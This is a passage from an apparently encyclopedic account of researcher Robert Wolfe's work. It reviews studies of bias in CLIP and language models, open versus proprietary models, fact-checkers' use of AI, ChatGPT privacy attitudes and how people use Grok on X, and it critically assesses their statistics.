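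ViT-L14 had the highest d of all for medicine, so a model can look unbiased on one test of objectification and strongly biased on another. With only 20 photographs per group, a few unusual ones could also change a result.

The last experiment compared images of girls and boys aged 12 to 18 from two generators, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion. An automatic classifier flagged up to 73 percent of VQGAN-CLIP's images of girls as sexualized and up to 42 percent of Stable Diffusion's, depending on the age. The rate for boys never exceeded 9 percent.

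To check the classifier, two researchers each rated 200 of the images generated for age 18. Their individual ratings flagged 75 and 88 percent of the female images, compared with the classifier's 47 percent, and 9 and 12 percent of the male images, compared with its 3 percent. The classifier therefore undercounted, and the gap between the sexes does not depend on it. The researchers did not view any images of minors, and they withheld the code for generating them.

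### What predicts a bias

OpenCLIP and OpenAI's ViT-B32 share a design but were trained on different data, and OpenCLIP had the larger effect for every emotion. Comparing one pair of models is not enough to establish that the data caused the difference. Wolfe returned to the question in October 2024, when he published three papers at AIES with Howe and Alexis Hiniker, the co-chairs of his doctorate. Aayushi Dangol, another doctoral student, co-wrote two of them.

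In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024), Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues tested 43 CLIP models for the snap judgments people make about strangers from their faces. Nine of the models came from OpenAI, five had been adapted to faces, and other researchers had trained the remaining 29 on datasets of different sizes to study the effects of scale.

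The human data covered 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, from hair color to trustworthiness. For each attribute, Wolfe and colleagues gave CLIP two opposite descriptions and calculated

association = cos(face, "a photo of someone who is trustworthy") − cos(face, "a photo of someone who is devious")

They then correlated these values with the human ratings across all the faces. A high correlation means that CLIP's associations resemble people's impressions, not that those associations are accurate. The table gives the average correlation by the number of image-text pairs the models were trained on.

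| Attribute | 80 million | 407 million | 2.32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | .76 | .86 | .88 |
| Cute | .41 | .67 | .65 |
| Smart | .25 | .45 | .42 |
| Gay | .30 | .41 | .49 |
| Trustworthy | -.06 | .04 | .36 |

According to the abstract, human-like impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality "emerge only in models trained on the largest dataset". This is accurate for trustworthiness, but the correlation for sexuality was already .30 with the smallest dataset and rose steadily as the datasets grew. Impressions of intelligence, which is also not visible in a face, did not improve beyond 407 million pairs.

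The best predictor of how closely CLIP matched human judgments of an attribute was how much people agreed about it. Across the 34 attributes, the two correlated at .72 to .76, depending on the model family. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that CLIP more readily learns biases that are widely shared in a society. But people also agree most about visible attributes, such as smiling or age, and CLIP would learn these easily whether or not they involved bias. The result may therefore partly reflect how visible an attribute is.

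A regression on 27 of the models estimated the effects of dataset size and model size separately. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest raised the predicted correlation by about .08, a significant but modest effect. Model size had no significant effect, which the researchers took as a sign that CLIP had learned a prejudice from its data rather than a more precise way of reading faces.

However, the regression was very unlikely to detect an effect of model size. It included the sizes of the image and text networks as separate variables, and both estimates had large standard errors (about 3.7 and 5.5, compared with .02 for dataset size), probably because the two sizes rise together across the only three model designs in the analysis.

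By contrast, *Data Matters Most*, a 2025 comparison of CLIP and OpenCLIP, found that a larger image network reduced gender skew in OpenAI's models but increased both gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP. It measured skew on sets of face photographs, not similarity to human impressions, so both results can be right.

The evidence on training data is stronger. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 EATs on 131 CLIP models, which covered 26 training datasets and 55 designs. The choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, while design made little difference. Caliskan was a co-author, so the study is not a fully independent check on the earlier work, but it draws on much broader evidence.

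Wolfe and colleagues had recommended more careful selection of training data, but Ghate and colleagues found that the usual kind of selection can increase bias. Developers often use a neural network to keep the image-caption pairs that most improve accuracy, and models trained on such data had bias scores about 0.6 higher in d than the baseline. Selection meant to reduce bias would therefore have to target it directly.

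Ghate and colleagues cite an earlier study of nine CLIP models, by Berg and colleagues, in which larger datasets tended to go with less gender bias, so more data may not always mean more bias.

### Teenagers in English and Nepali models

*Representation Bias of Adolescents in AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models portray teenagers with how teenagers in the United States and Nepal describe themselves. According to the University of Washington (2025), the work began when Wolfe asked a model to complete a sentence about what a teenager did at school, and the model filled in "died". Dangol, who grew up in Nepal, translated the Nepali material.

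The researchers drew on an earlier study of teenagers in American films to write 15 sentence openings, such as "With their friends, the teenager". Each model completed every opening 15 times. Social problems such as violence, drug use and mental illness appeared in 30 percent of completions from GPT2-XL, 29 percent from Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and 13 percent from a small Nepali version of GPT-2.

In workshops, 13 American and 18 Nepali teenagers completed the same openings. Fewer than 4 percent of the American answers and fewer than 1 percent of the Nepali ones mentioned social problems. The teenagers mostly wrote about homework, video games, chores and friends.

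They also rated how well 20 traits describe teenagers. The ratings had no significant correlation with the cosine similarity between each trait and "teenager" in any of four word embeddings (-.23 to .06). Wolfe told the University of Washington that the two were "completely uncorrelated". With only 20 traits, though, a correlation had to reach about .44 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

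Wolfe and colleagues attributed the models' portrayal to news coverage. Many completions read like newspaper reports, and some included the name of a news outlet or a photo agency credit. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not compare the completions with a sample of real news stories. They also did not give the models sentences about adults, so the 30 percent has no baseline. A model trained on a lot of news may write about adults in trouble nearly as often.

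The word embeddings provide better evidence that teenagers are treated differently from other age groups. For this analysis, the researchers kept only words closer to "teenager" than to words for children, adults and older people. In one English embedding, about 28 percent of the 1,000 most common of these words still related to violence. The lower figure for the Nepali language model is harder to interpret, because that model is smaller and learned from different kinds of text.

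Press coverage focused on the contrast between the languages. The university's article put the Nepali figure closer to 10 percent, and GeekWire repeated that number, but the figure in the paper is 13 percent. The American teenagers wanted AI to show how varied teenagers are, while the Nepali teenagers wanted it to give a more positive picture.

### ML-EAT: what a single effect size can hide

The test of professional women has a weakness that all EATs share. It compares two groups on two sets of phrases at once, so different situations can produce the same d. In this invented example, the numbers are average cosine similarities:

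| Photographs | Sexual phrases | Job titles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | .20 | .22 | -.02 |
| Men | .18 | .26 | -.08 |

The women's difference is .06 higher than the men's, so d is positive, even though the women's photographs are closer to the job titles than to the sexual phrases. Two thirds of the gap arises because the men's photographs are even closer to the job titles. This is still a bias, but a report might wrongly describe it as an association between professional women and sex.

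*ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) addressed this by reporting the result at three levels. The top level is the ordinary d. The middle level gives each group its own effect size, which shows whether the group leans toward one set of attributes, the other or neither. Three possibilities for each of two groups give nine patterns. The bottom level gives the association of each group with each set of attributes separately, like the four similarities in the example.

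The comparison of musical instruments with weapons gave an effect size (d) of 1.53, and the comparison of young with old people gave 1.21. Both are very large, but the lower levels of the method showed that they came from different patterns. In CLIP, one score for race changed sign when the researchers reworded the prompt. The bottom level can also show when cosine similarity works poorly in a model, which makes the test unreliable.

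ML-EAT makes a score easier to interpret, but it does not show that the score matters outside the embedding.

### Does bias in embeddings predict bias in use?

The main objection to EATs, which Wolfe and colleagues acknowledged in the ML-EAT paper, is that intrinsic bias may not predict downstream bias. This matters a great deal when the aim is to warn people about a product, but less when researchers use embeddings to study a society's attitudes, as Wolfe and colleagues intended for ML-EAT.

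In the objectification study, Wolfe and colleagues argued that CLIP is a special case because it uses cosine similarity to choose its answers. They described d as a measure of how likely a bias is to affect the output. This overstates what d shows, because a large d can come from very small differences.

Their own results are mixed. The captioning program used ViT-B32, which had a large effect size (d) for anger, and its captions left out anger, but this shows agreement in only one model. A stronger test would be to build the same program on ViT-L14 and check whether the captions mention emotion equally often for both kinds of photograph.

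The facial-impression study also tested Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, an image generator that uses CLIP to process its prompts. Wolfe and colleagues checked whether its pictures of, for example, "attractive" and "ugly" people matched human impressions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, attractiveness scored 0.98 but trustworthiness only 0.12, the lowest of the 34 attributes, so the impression of trustworthiness that CLIP had learned from the largest dataset hardly appeared in the pictures. The pictures also showed racial bias, with white people looking more dominant (d = 1.75) and more attractive (d = 0.95) than Black people.

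The study by Ghate and colleagues does not answer the objection, because the "downstream performance" in its title means accuracy on 35 image tasks, not bias in an application. The correlations with accuracy were often between .3 and .8, and one of the highest, .78, was for instruments and weapons. Models that are better at recognizing things also have clearer associations, including harmless ones. The finding is a warning that better models will not be fairer by default.

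A different objection concerns the test materials. Ghate and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant items in standard EATs with ones that people had rated. In text-only tests, the variance of the scores fell by 34 percent, which suggests that much of the earlier variation came from the choice of words.

Photographs can also mislead tests of gender bias, because a model that responds to the objects in a picture could appear to respond to the person's gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four widely used collections of photographs. Given only a list of the objects in a picture, a simple classifier could guess the person's gender correctly 71 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

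Hirota and colleagues then altered the pictures without changing the people. They scored bias in CLIP models by how unevenly men and women appear among the top results for a search such as "a photo of a nurse". Hiding 10 percent of the objects changed the bias score of CLIP ViT-B/32 by an average of 16.6 percent. The largest change was 43 percent in any CLIP model and 175 percent in models that answer questions in words. These are percentages of the original score, so even a small bias can show a large percentage change.

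The study did not test EATs, but its criticism applies to some of Wolfe's experiments more than others. It has little bearing on the photographs of clothed and partly clothed women, since the same women posed in both sets. But in the Google photographs of professionals, male and female doctors may differ in their surroundings, clothes or smiles. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* found that facial expression affects CLIP's social judgments more than age does.

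*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in the dataset used to train OpenCLIP and audits how its biases carry over to models. Because LAION-400M is public, labels like these could also help test whether words missing from captions explain the white default.

### Newer models

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) continues the work on the reliability of the tests. It addresses embeddings that crowd into a few directions, the problem Wolfe and Caliskan had encountered in GPT-2, and proposes whitening the embeddings before the test to even out the variation among directions.

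Newer vision-language models answer questions in words, and developers train many of them to avoid judging people by their appearance. If a model declines to guess whether someone is trustworthy, asking it directly reveals little about the associations it has learned. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for ways to measure bias that do not depend on these safeguards.

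Some models do answer, and Hirota and colleagues cite a study by Girrbach and colleagues in which models such as LLaVA and InternVL more often called women "friendly" and men "arrogant". Wolfe similarly said, when discussing the study of teenagers, that some of the explicit toxicity was gone from newer language models, but that biases from the original training could persist and affect answers in less obvious ways.

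## Open models, fact-checking and the move to Rutgers, 2023 to 2026

During his doctorate, Wolfe came to treat bias as one part of epistemic risk, the risk that AI makes it harder for people to obtain reliable knowledge. Models that invent answers and companies that disclose little about how their models work also contribute to this risk. According to his CV, Wolfe was already lecturing to undergraduates on AI bias and epistemic risk in fall 2022.

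In his 2025 dissertation, *Approaches to Epistemic Risk in Generative and General-Purpose AI*, Wolfe argued that general-purpose models could reshape search, social media and online journalism, and may make information less reliable without ways to manage the risks. He divided his research into measurement, design and transparency in *Quantitative and Organizational Approaches to Epistemic Risk in Generative and General-Purpose AI*. For transparency, he proposed adapting small open models on consumer-grade hardware and helping organizations choose between open and proprietary models.

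Howe and Hiniker co-chaired Wolfe's doctoral committee, and the other members were Tanushree Mitra and Leilani Battle. His CV does not list Caliskan, his master's adviser, as a member.

### Small open models against ChatGPT

OpenAI has not disclosed the size or training data of the models behind ChatGPT, and it can change or withdraw them without telling users. A laboratory that needs reproducible results or handles medical records may therefore prefer an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. *Laboratory-Scale AI* (Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues, 2024) tested how much accuracy such a laboratory would lose if it could afford only one cheap graphics card.

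They compared GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo with three open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters each: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Falcon-7B-Instruct. To fit each open model onto a GPU that rented for $0.32 an hour, they stored its parameters in four bits each. They left those parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, a method called qLoRA.

The models had three main tasks: deciding whether a property deed and a voter record named the same person (700 training examples), deciding whether a piece of evidence supported a claim about the climate (4,298), and summarizing a conversation between a doctor and a patient (1,201). The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and, for summaries, BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare a model's summary with a reference. "Prompted" models were given three examples in the prompt, while "tuned" models were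 trained on the whole training set once.

| Model | Records, prompted | Records, tuned | Climate, prompted | Climate, tuned | Summaries, prompted | Summaries, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | .97 | – | .72 | – | .80 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .78 | .97 | .52 | .73 | .79 | .85 |
| Mistral | .82 | .97 | .59 | .75 | .80 | .81 |
| LLaMA-2 | .77 | .97 | .24 | .74 | .79 | .80 |
| Falcon | .60 | .96 | .16 | .73 | .74 | .78 |

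Tuning closed the gap on records and climate claims. Mistral's lead over GPT-4-Turbo on climate claims was about 46 of 1,535 answers, which is close to what chance could produce. The comparison also favors the open models, because they were tuned on thousands of examples and GPT-4-Turbo was given only three. OpenAI offered tuning of GPT-4-Turbo only through an experimental program. Tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is a fairer comparison, did about as well as the open models on the first two tasks and better on summaries.

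Tuning Mistral on the climate claims took 10.9 hours and cost $3.49. Checking all 1,535 test claims with the tuned model cost $0.29, compared with $2.60 for GPT-4-Turbo, but took 55 minutes instead of 19. The limited availability of graphics cards from cloud providers was a bigger problem for the researchers than the price.

The results on responsible use are less favorable. When the models sorted online comments into toxic and non-toxic, the tuned open models were right 48 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and 50 percent for guessing. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that the open models were more biased by gender, because their accuracy fell as low as 11 percent for one group. But each group combined a gender with a label, such as non-toxic comments that mention men. A model that called nearly everything toxic would score just as badly without treating men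 and women differently.

They also tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any single record. On true-or-false medical questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from .65 without it to .59 with the loosest setting and .57 with the strictest.

In another test, the researchers asked questions about scientific papers but withheld the text, so the models should have declined to answer. Tuning raised LLaMA-2's rate of declining from 0 to 99 percent and Falcon's from 2 to 65. It lowered the rate for the two models that were best at answering, Mistral (from 70 to 38) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (from 93 to 53). Wolfe later worked with Chenjun Xu, Bingbing Wen and others on this kind of overconfidence. Their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, aims to improve the confidence estimates that models express in words.

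Open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2023. In *AgentFloor* (2026), the open model Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, scored within ten percentage points of GPT-5 across 30 tasks that involved using software tools. GPT-5 was better at long plans with lasting constraints, though neither model was reliable at them. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored .326 for drawing conclusions from health research, and OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored .337. The benchmark cannot reliably detect a gap that small, but DeepSeek may have seen some of the test material in training. Both OpenAI models date from 2025, and the company has since released stronger ones.

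Small models have also become more useful. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter open model conducted research interviews by chat, and people's answers were as on-topic as those given to non-expert human interviewers. The study also notes that the makers of models such as Mistral do not document their training data. Wolfe and colleagues had not required such documentation in their definition of an open model, so a model can meet that definition without being fully transparent.

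### Why fact-checkers choose open or closed models

A language model can write a convincing verdict without the evidence that fact-checkers have to show. Wolfe and Mitra interviewed 38 fact-checkers for *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, presented at FAccT in 2024. According to Wolfe's summary, they cataloged the uses of generative AI that fact-checkers had adopted, were developing or imagined, and the epistemic problems that held back further use. They also proposed that researchers treat verification as a separate dimension when describing what generative AI is for.

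Their companion paper at AIES that year examined why fact-checking organizations use open models and what difficulties they face. One motive is control over data. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, cite both studies in explaining that some organizations use open models to avoid exposing their own or their clients' data. Speed and access to hardware, which had been problems in Wolfe's own experiments, are likely reasons to stay with a proprietary service.

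Wolfe's position seems to have softened between these projects. *Laboratory-Scale AI* described closed commercial models as incompatible with the transparency and privacy that government, research and healthcare need. In the dissertation, Wolfe instead proposed that each organization choose a model based on its needs.

Academic researchers have more reason to prefer open models because they often need to examine or alter the model. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that open models allow some kinds of research that closed ones do not. Nearly 90 percent of the papers in its sample had an author at an academic institution.

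### CLIP in the classroom

Wolfe also helped turn CLIP, the subject of his earlier audits, into a teaching tool. In 2023 and 2024 he developed a system that let children at a Seattle school question image-and-text models and discuss whether they were fair. Aayushi Dangol led several related studies. In one, children used a program called CLIP4KIDS and described the model's biases as "assumptions" and "stereotypes". In another, CLIP controlled a smart door lock to show children zero-shot classification at work. A third used visual logic puzzles to help children spot errors in an AI's reasoning.

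### The move to Rutgers

Wolfe started a tenure-track position in library and information science at Rutgers in 2025. According to Rutgers, he was a founding member of the University of Washington's AI Clinic, which helps academics and community members use general-purpose AI responsibly. His current research covers privacy norms around chatbots, AI in high-stakes information work and AI on social media.

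Wolfe is still listed as a doctoral student on his University of Washington profile, although the profile includes his papers from 2026. One introduces SusBench, which tests whether AI agents that operate a computer fall for dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. Another examines how teachers negotiate the role of generative AI in their work.

### What ChatGPT users think about sharing their chats

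Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users about chatbot privacy, with Wolfe as senior author. About 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, but 47 percent had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35 percent had discussed their personal finances.

The main experiment used Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which sharing information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a patient may want a doctor to know something that an advertiser should not. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the country, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had consented, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying information. Participants rated each scenario from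 0 to 100 on how appropriate and how concerning it was, which gave 9,000 judgments on each scale.

A regression then estimated the effect of each detail, accounting for some people giving higher ratings than others. In the baseline scenario, a US hospital asks for consent, anonymizes the chats and removes identifying information. An asterisk marks a significant effect.

| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness | Concern |
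|---|---|---|
| User neither asked nor told | -4.15* | +2.42* |
| User told but not asked | -0.37 | +0.23 |
| Chats not anonymized | -1.36* | +1.12 |
| Identifying information left in | -2.03* | +2.33* |

The recipient, purpose, country and type of conversation had no significant effect on participants' ratings. Participants rated a hospital no better than an insurance company or a big technology company. The published appropriateness figures for country are identical to those for two of the recipients, probably because of a copying error, but the figures for concern also show no effect of country.

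The safeguards made little difference. The model predicts an appropriateness of 41 with all of them in place and 34 with none, both below the neutral 50. Tran and colleagues wrote that being asked in advance mattered most to participants, but their estimates do not show this. Telling people did almost as well as asking them, so participants objected mainly to secrecy.

Recipient and purpose may have shown no effect partly because of how people read the scenarios. The details always appeared in the same order, and the three that had an effect came last, so participants who skipped to the end of each scenario would produce the same pattern of results. In a pilot, the researchers required participants to spend at least five seconds on each scenario. They dropped the rule because it noticeably lengthened the survey, which means some people must have been reading faster than that. Shuffling the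 details would show whether participants were skipping to the end.

The survey also asked what people would share with a chatbot in return for more personalized answers. On a scale where 50 is neutral, willingness averaged 17 for access to email, 21 for access to a device and 35 for search history. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised these figures by only 2 to 8 points. The abstract says that participants "uniformly" refused to share such data, but responses varied widely, and most people were willing to share their chatbot history (63). Tran and colleagues added these questions after preregistering the study (publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance), and they warn that this makes the answers weaker evidence.

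### How people use Grok on X

Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when someone writes "@grok" in a post on the social network X. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues studied these exchanges in *Grok in the Wild* (2026). Katelyn Mei and Wolfe contributed equally to the study, which appeared as a preprint in February 2026 and then at ICWSM, a conference on social media.

The researchers collected 41,735 English-language interactions between August and November 2025. They read about 1,000 of them closely and identified ten roles that Grok plays. They then used Google's Gemini, a language model, to assign one role to each interaction.

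| Role | What users want from Grok or do with it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Get information on any subject | 34.6% |
| Advocate | Get support for their side of an argument | 19.4% |
| Adversary | Argue with it | 12.2% |
| Truth arbiter | Settle whether a disputed claim is true | 11.2% |
| Creative partner | Write, joke or play a game with it | 7.4% |
| Platform guardian | Have it correct or rebuke others, or praise it for doing so | 5.3% |
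| Stooge | Attack it as a mouthpiece for Musk or the media | 5.0% |
| Platform insider | Learn about X and its users | 3.0% |
| Research subject | Ask about Grok itself | 1.4% |
| Advisor | Get advice or an opinion | 0.6% |

Grok was an advocate, adversary or truth arbiter in 42.8 percent of interactions. Mei and colleagues see this as the main difference from private chatbots, which people use more for writing, learning and looking things up. Users whose profiles expressed patriotism and conservatism were more likely than average to enlist Grok as an advocate (30.5 percent) and to argue with it (16.9 percent).

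On 99 test conversations, Gemini agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. But the 0.6 percent figure for advice is doubtful. The researchers found it surprisingly low, and when they let an interaction belong to several categories, 12.8 percent involved a request for an opinion or advice. If the true share were 0.6 percent, the test conversations would probably include at most one such case, too few to check Gemini's accuracy on that role.

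Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. This gap is weak evidence about Grok, because replies deep in a thread tend to have few readers whoever writes them, and the study has no figures for human replies. But Grok posted about 13,000 replies an hour, so at the sample's average of 147 views each, its replies received roughly 46 million views a day in total.

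*Asking Grok* (2026) analyzed 169,137 replies and also found that they reached limited audiences. People mostly wanted context or verification, and most called on Grok only once.

Mei and colleagues show that people treat Grok as an authority on disputed facts. They did not measure how often Grok's verdicts were correct, so their study does not show whether this leaves people better or worse informed.

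### Wolfe's views on AI and policy

Wolfe states his views most directly in *Volitional AI: The Epistemic Risks of Generative AI Demand Visible Leadership*, a position paper with Mitra and Howe that his CV lists as under submission. The three discuss how generative AI affects public trust and argue that people should treat generative models as epistemic infrastructure. The term suggests that a society relies on these models for knowledge much as it relies on libraries or the press.

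In *Laboratory-Scale AI*, Wolfe and colleagues hoped for an AI future "not wed to the interests of Big Tech corporations". They acknowledged that small laboratories still depend on others for the expensive initial training of open models.

Wolfe's recent papers with colleagues make more specific recommendations. In the privacy study, he and his coauthors call for policies on consent, anonymization and the removal of personal information, and warn AI companies against assuming that users will let agents combine their data from different services. They doubt that standard consent notices are enough, because users often do not realize how much they disclose to a chatbot. In the Grok study, he and his coauthors ask platforms to describe a model's views and behavior more systematically than xAI does by publishing Grok's instructions. They also call for public policy on which interactions with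 language models social media users consent to, since Grok can retrieve and analyze information about those users. Wolfe does not take a position on AI alignment or catastrophic risk in any of these texts.
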